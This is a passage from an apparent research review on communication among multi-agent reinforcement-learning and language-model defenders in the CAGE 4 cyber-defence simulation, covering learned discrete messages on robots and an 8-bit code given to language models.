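Popa and colleagues first gave both defenders the same abilities, as in the earlier work with DIAL. Over 20 million training steps, CommFormer averaged −6.54 ± 5.11 and DIAL −7.9 ± 14.39. They describe the overall performance as comparable, but CommFormer reached a nearly stable policy almost four times faster, so its advantage was mainly in the speed and stability of learning.

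Their second experiment is more informative about communication because it adds a firewall agent that cannot see attacks. This agent can only block traffic, and it observes only which traffic is already blocked. The team of agents averaged −9.18 ± 8.89 over 5 million steps. In one logged episode, a defender noticed a scan and the firewall agent then blocked traffic to that part of the network. Popa and colleagues interpret this as a response to the defender's message.

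The firewall agent might have blocked traffic at the right moment even without the message. The attacker in this simulation follows a fixed script, so an agent with no view of the attack could learn roughly when to expect it, as StarCraft agents learned to win some battles without observing anything. Replaying the logged step with a different message would show whether the message mattered, as would training the same team with the firewall agent's incoming links removed.

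In a third experiment, Popa and colleagues assigned a defender to every machine, so each one saw very little. In the logs, defenders again analysed and restored machines after receiving a partner's observations. Training became unstable, however, so the researchers had to increase the penalty for unnecessary analysis and reduce the penalty for well-coordinated blocking. These changes make the scores hard to compare with those of the other two experiments.

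### Discrete messages on physical robots

Robots can also communicate in either real numbers or discrete symbols, though a digital radio link sends bits in both cases. Freed, Sartoretti and Choset (2020), in *Simultaneous Policy and Discrete Communication Learning for Multi-Agent Cooperation*, trained agents to navigate together in a task that required exchanging information, then ran the trained policies on physical robots.

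Their main concern was the size of the agents' networks. A network that treats every possible message as a separate option needs $2^k$ outputs for a message of $k$ bits, or 256 outputs for 8 bits and more than a million for 20 bits. Freed and colleagues instead had the network choose each bit separately, which takes only $k$ outputs. The probability of a message $m$ with bits $m_1, \dots, m_k$ is then

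$$\pi(m \mid o) = \prod_{j=1}^{k} \pi_j(m_j \mid o),$$

where $o$ is the sender's observation. A CAGE 4 defender with 80 actions would need 88 outputs to choose an action and an 8-bit message this way. It would need 336 if it chose among whole messages, and 20,480 if it treated every combination of action and message as one option.

The shortcut restricts how a sender can explore. Suppose the sender is unsure whether to send 00 or 11 and gives each bit an even chance of being 1. It will also send 01 and 10, each a quarter of the time, even if those messages mean something unhelpful. The restriction no longer matters once the sender has settled on one message for each situation, because it can still produce all $2^k$ messages.

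Freed and colleagues also developed a new way to calculate the training update for messages. It uses known features of the environment to reduce noise and, unlike the Gumbel-Softmax approximation, is unbiased. Both changes sped up learning and improved the final policies on the navigation task.

The robot trials are evidence that policies with learned discrete messages can work outside a simulator. Freed and colleagues presented them as a demonstration that the techniques apply to real machines. A trial to measure how much the robots relied on the messages would also run them with altered messages, or compare them with silent robots under the same conditions, as Chauhan and Bera did in simulation.

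### Language models that are given a code

Language models already share a language, but they can't make much use of it in CAGE 4. An agent can send only eight bits per step, which is enough for one letter in the usual encoding. A warning such as "host 3 compromised" would take 18 steps to send, while an attacker in the simulator needs only six to break into a machine and gain full control of it. A language-model team therefore needs a compact code as much as a team of neural networks does.

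Castro and colleagues supplied one. The code uses all eight bits of the channel:

| Bits | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Whether the sender has detected malicious activity coming from the zones of defender 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 |
| 5 and 6 | State of the sender's own zones: no compromise, a scan or remote exploit, an intruder with a user's access, or one with an administrator's |
| 7 | Whether the sender is busy |

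Unlike any of the messages of Rigoni and colleagues, the first five bits can give a receiver information about its own zone. If bit 2 is 1 in a message to defender 2, it indicates that an intruder may be operating from defender 2's zone, even if that defender's own alerts show nothing.

At every step, a program turned each language-model defender's observation, including messages from its teammates, into text, and the model answered with an action and a reason. Castro and colleagues compared a team of five language models with a team of five KEEP agents that they had retrained with the same code. They tested the teams against several types of attacker, with two 500-step episodes per test. The KEEP team averaged −493, and a GPT-4o-mini team averaged −2,547. Against an attacker that concentrated on disrupting services, the language models did worse than no defence. They were also about 104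 times slower than the KEEP agents.

These scores are almost no evidence of the code's value, because Castro and colleagues ran neither team without it. The KEEP team scored −493, much worse than the −191 of the original KEEP, which sent no messages, but the attackers, the training and the number of episodes all differed. The language models' low score has other likely causes. Castro and colleagues deliberately left the reward function out of the instructions, and their descriptions of restoring machines and blocking traffic may have discouraged the models from doing either.

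The reasons the models gave for their actions are some evidence that they used teammates' messages. In a mixed team, OpenAI's o3-mini guarded headquarters alongside four KEEP agents. It sometimes removed processes or blocked traffic and explained that a teammate had reported a compromise. Castro and colleagues sorted its 499 decisions in one episode into four groups by stated reason. One group of 103 decisions included responses to both teammates' warnings and the model's own alerts, so not all of them were responses to teammates. Even when the model cited a message, it might have taken the same action without it. Rerunning the decision with a different message would test this.

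The models also misread the code. Sometimes o3-mini attributed a message from defender 3 to defender 4 or changed the meaning of an action. The first mistake may come from the order of the messages. TTCP's layout lists the other defenders in order and leaves out the receiver, so the fourth message that defender 4 receives comes from defender 3, and a model could mistake it for a message from defender 4. The models dated from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones would probably make fewer such mistakes.

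Agents that receive a code in their instructions don't have to find a shared one by trial and error, which is the hardest part of learning to communicate. A language model can follow the table of bits from the first step, and so can a newcomer with the same instructions. Agents in the Hanabi experiments of Chirra and colleagues benefited similarly from having their partners' conventions in writing.

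But a language-model defender cannot easily tell that it has misread the message code. Unlike agents in training, Castro and colleagues' models received no reward, and for each decision they were given only the instructions, the latest observation and their own last action. A model that attributed a warning to the wrong defender at one step could therefore repeat the mistake at the next.
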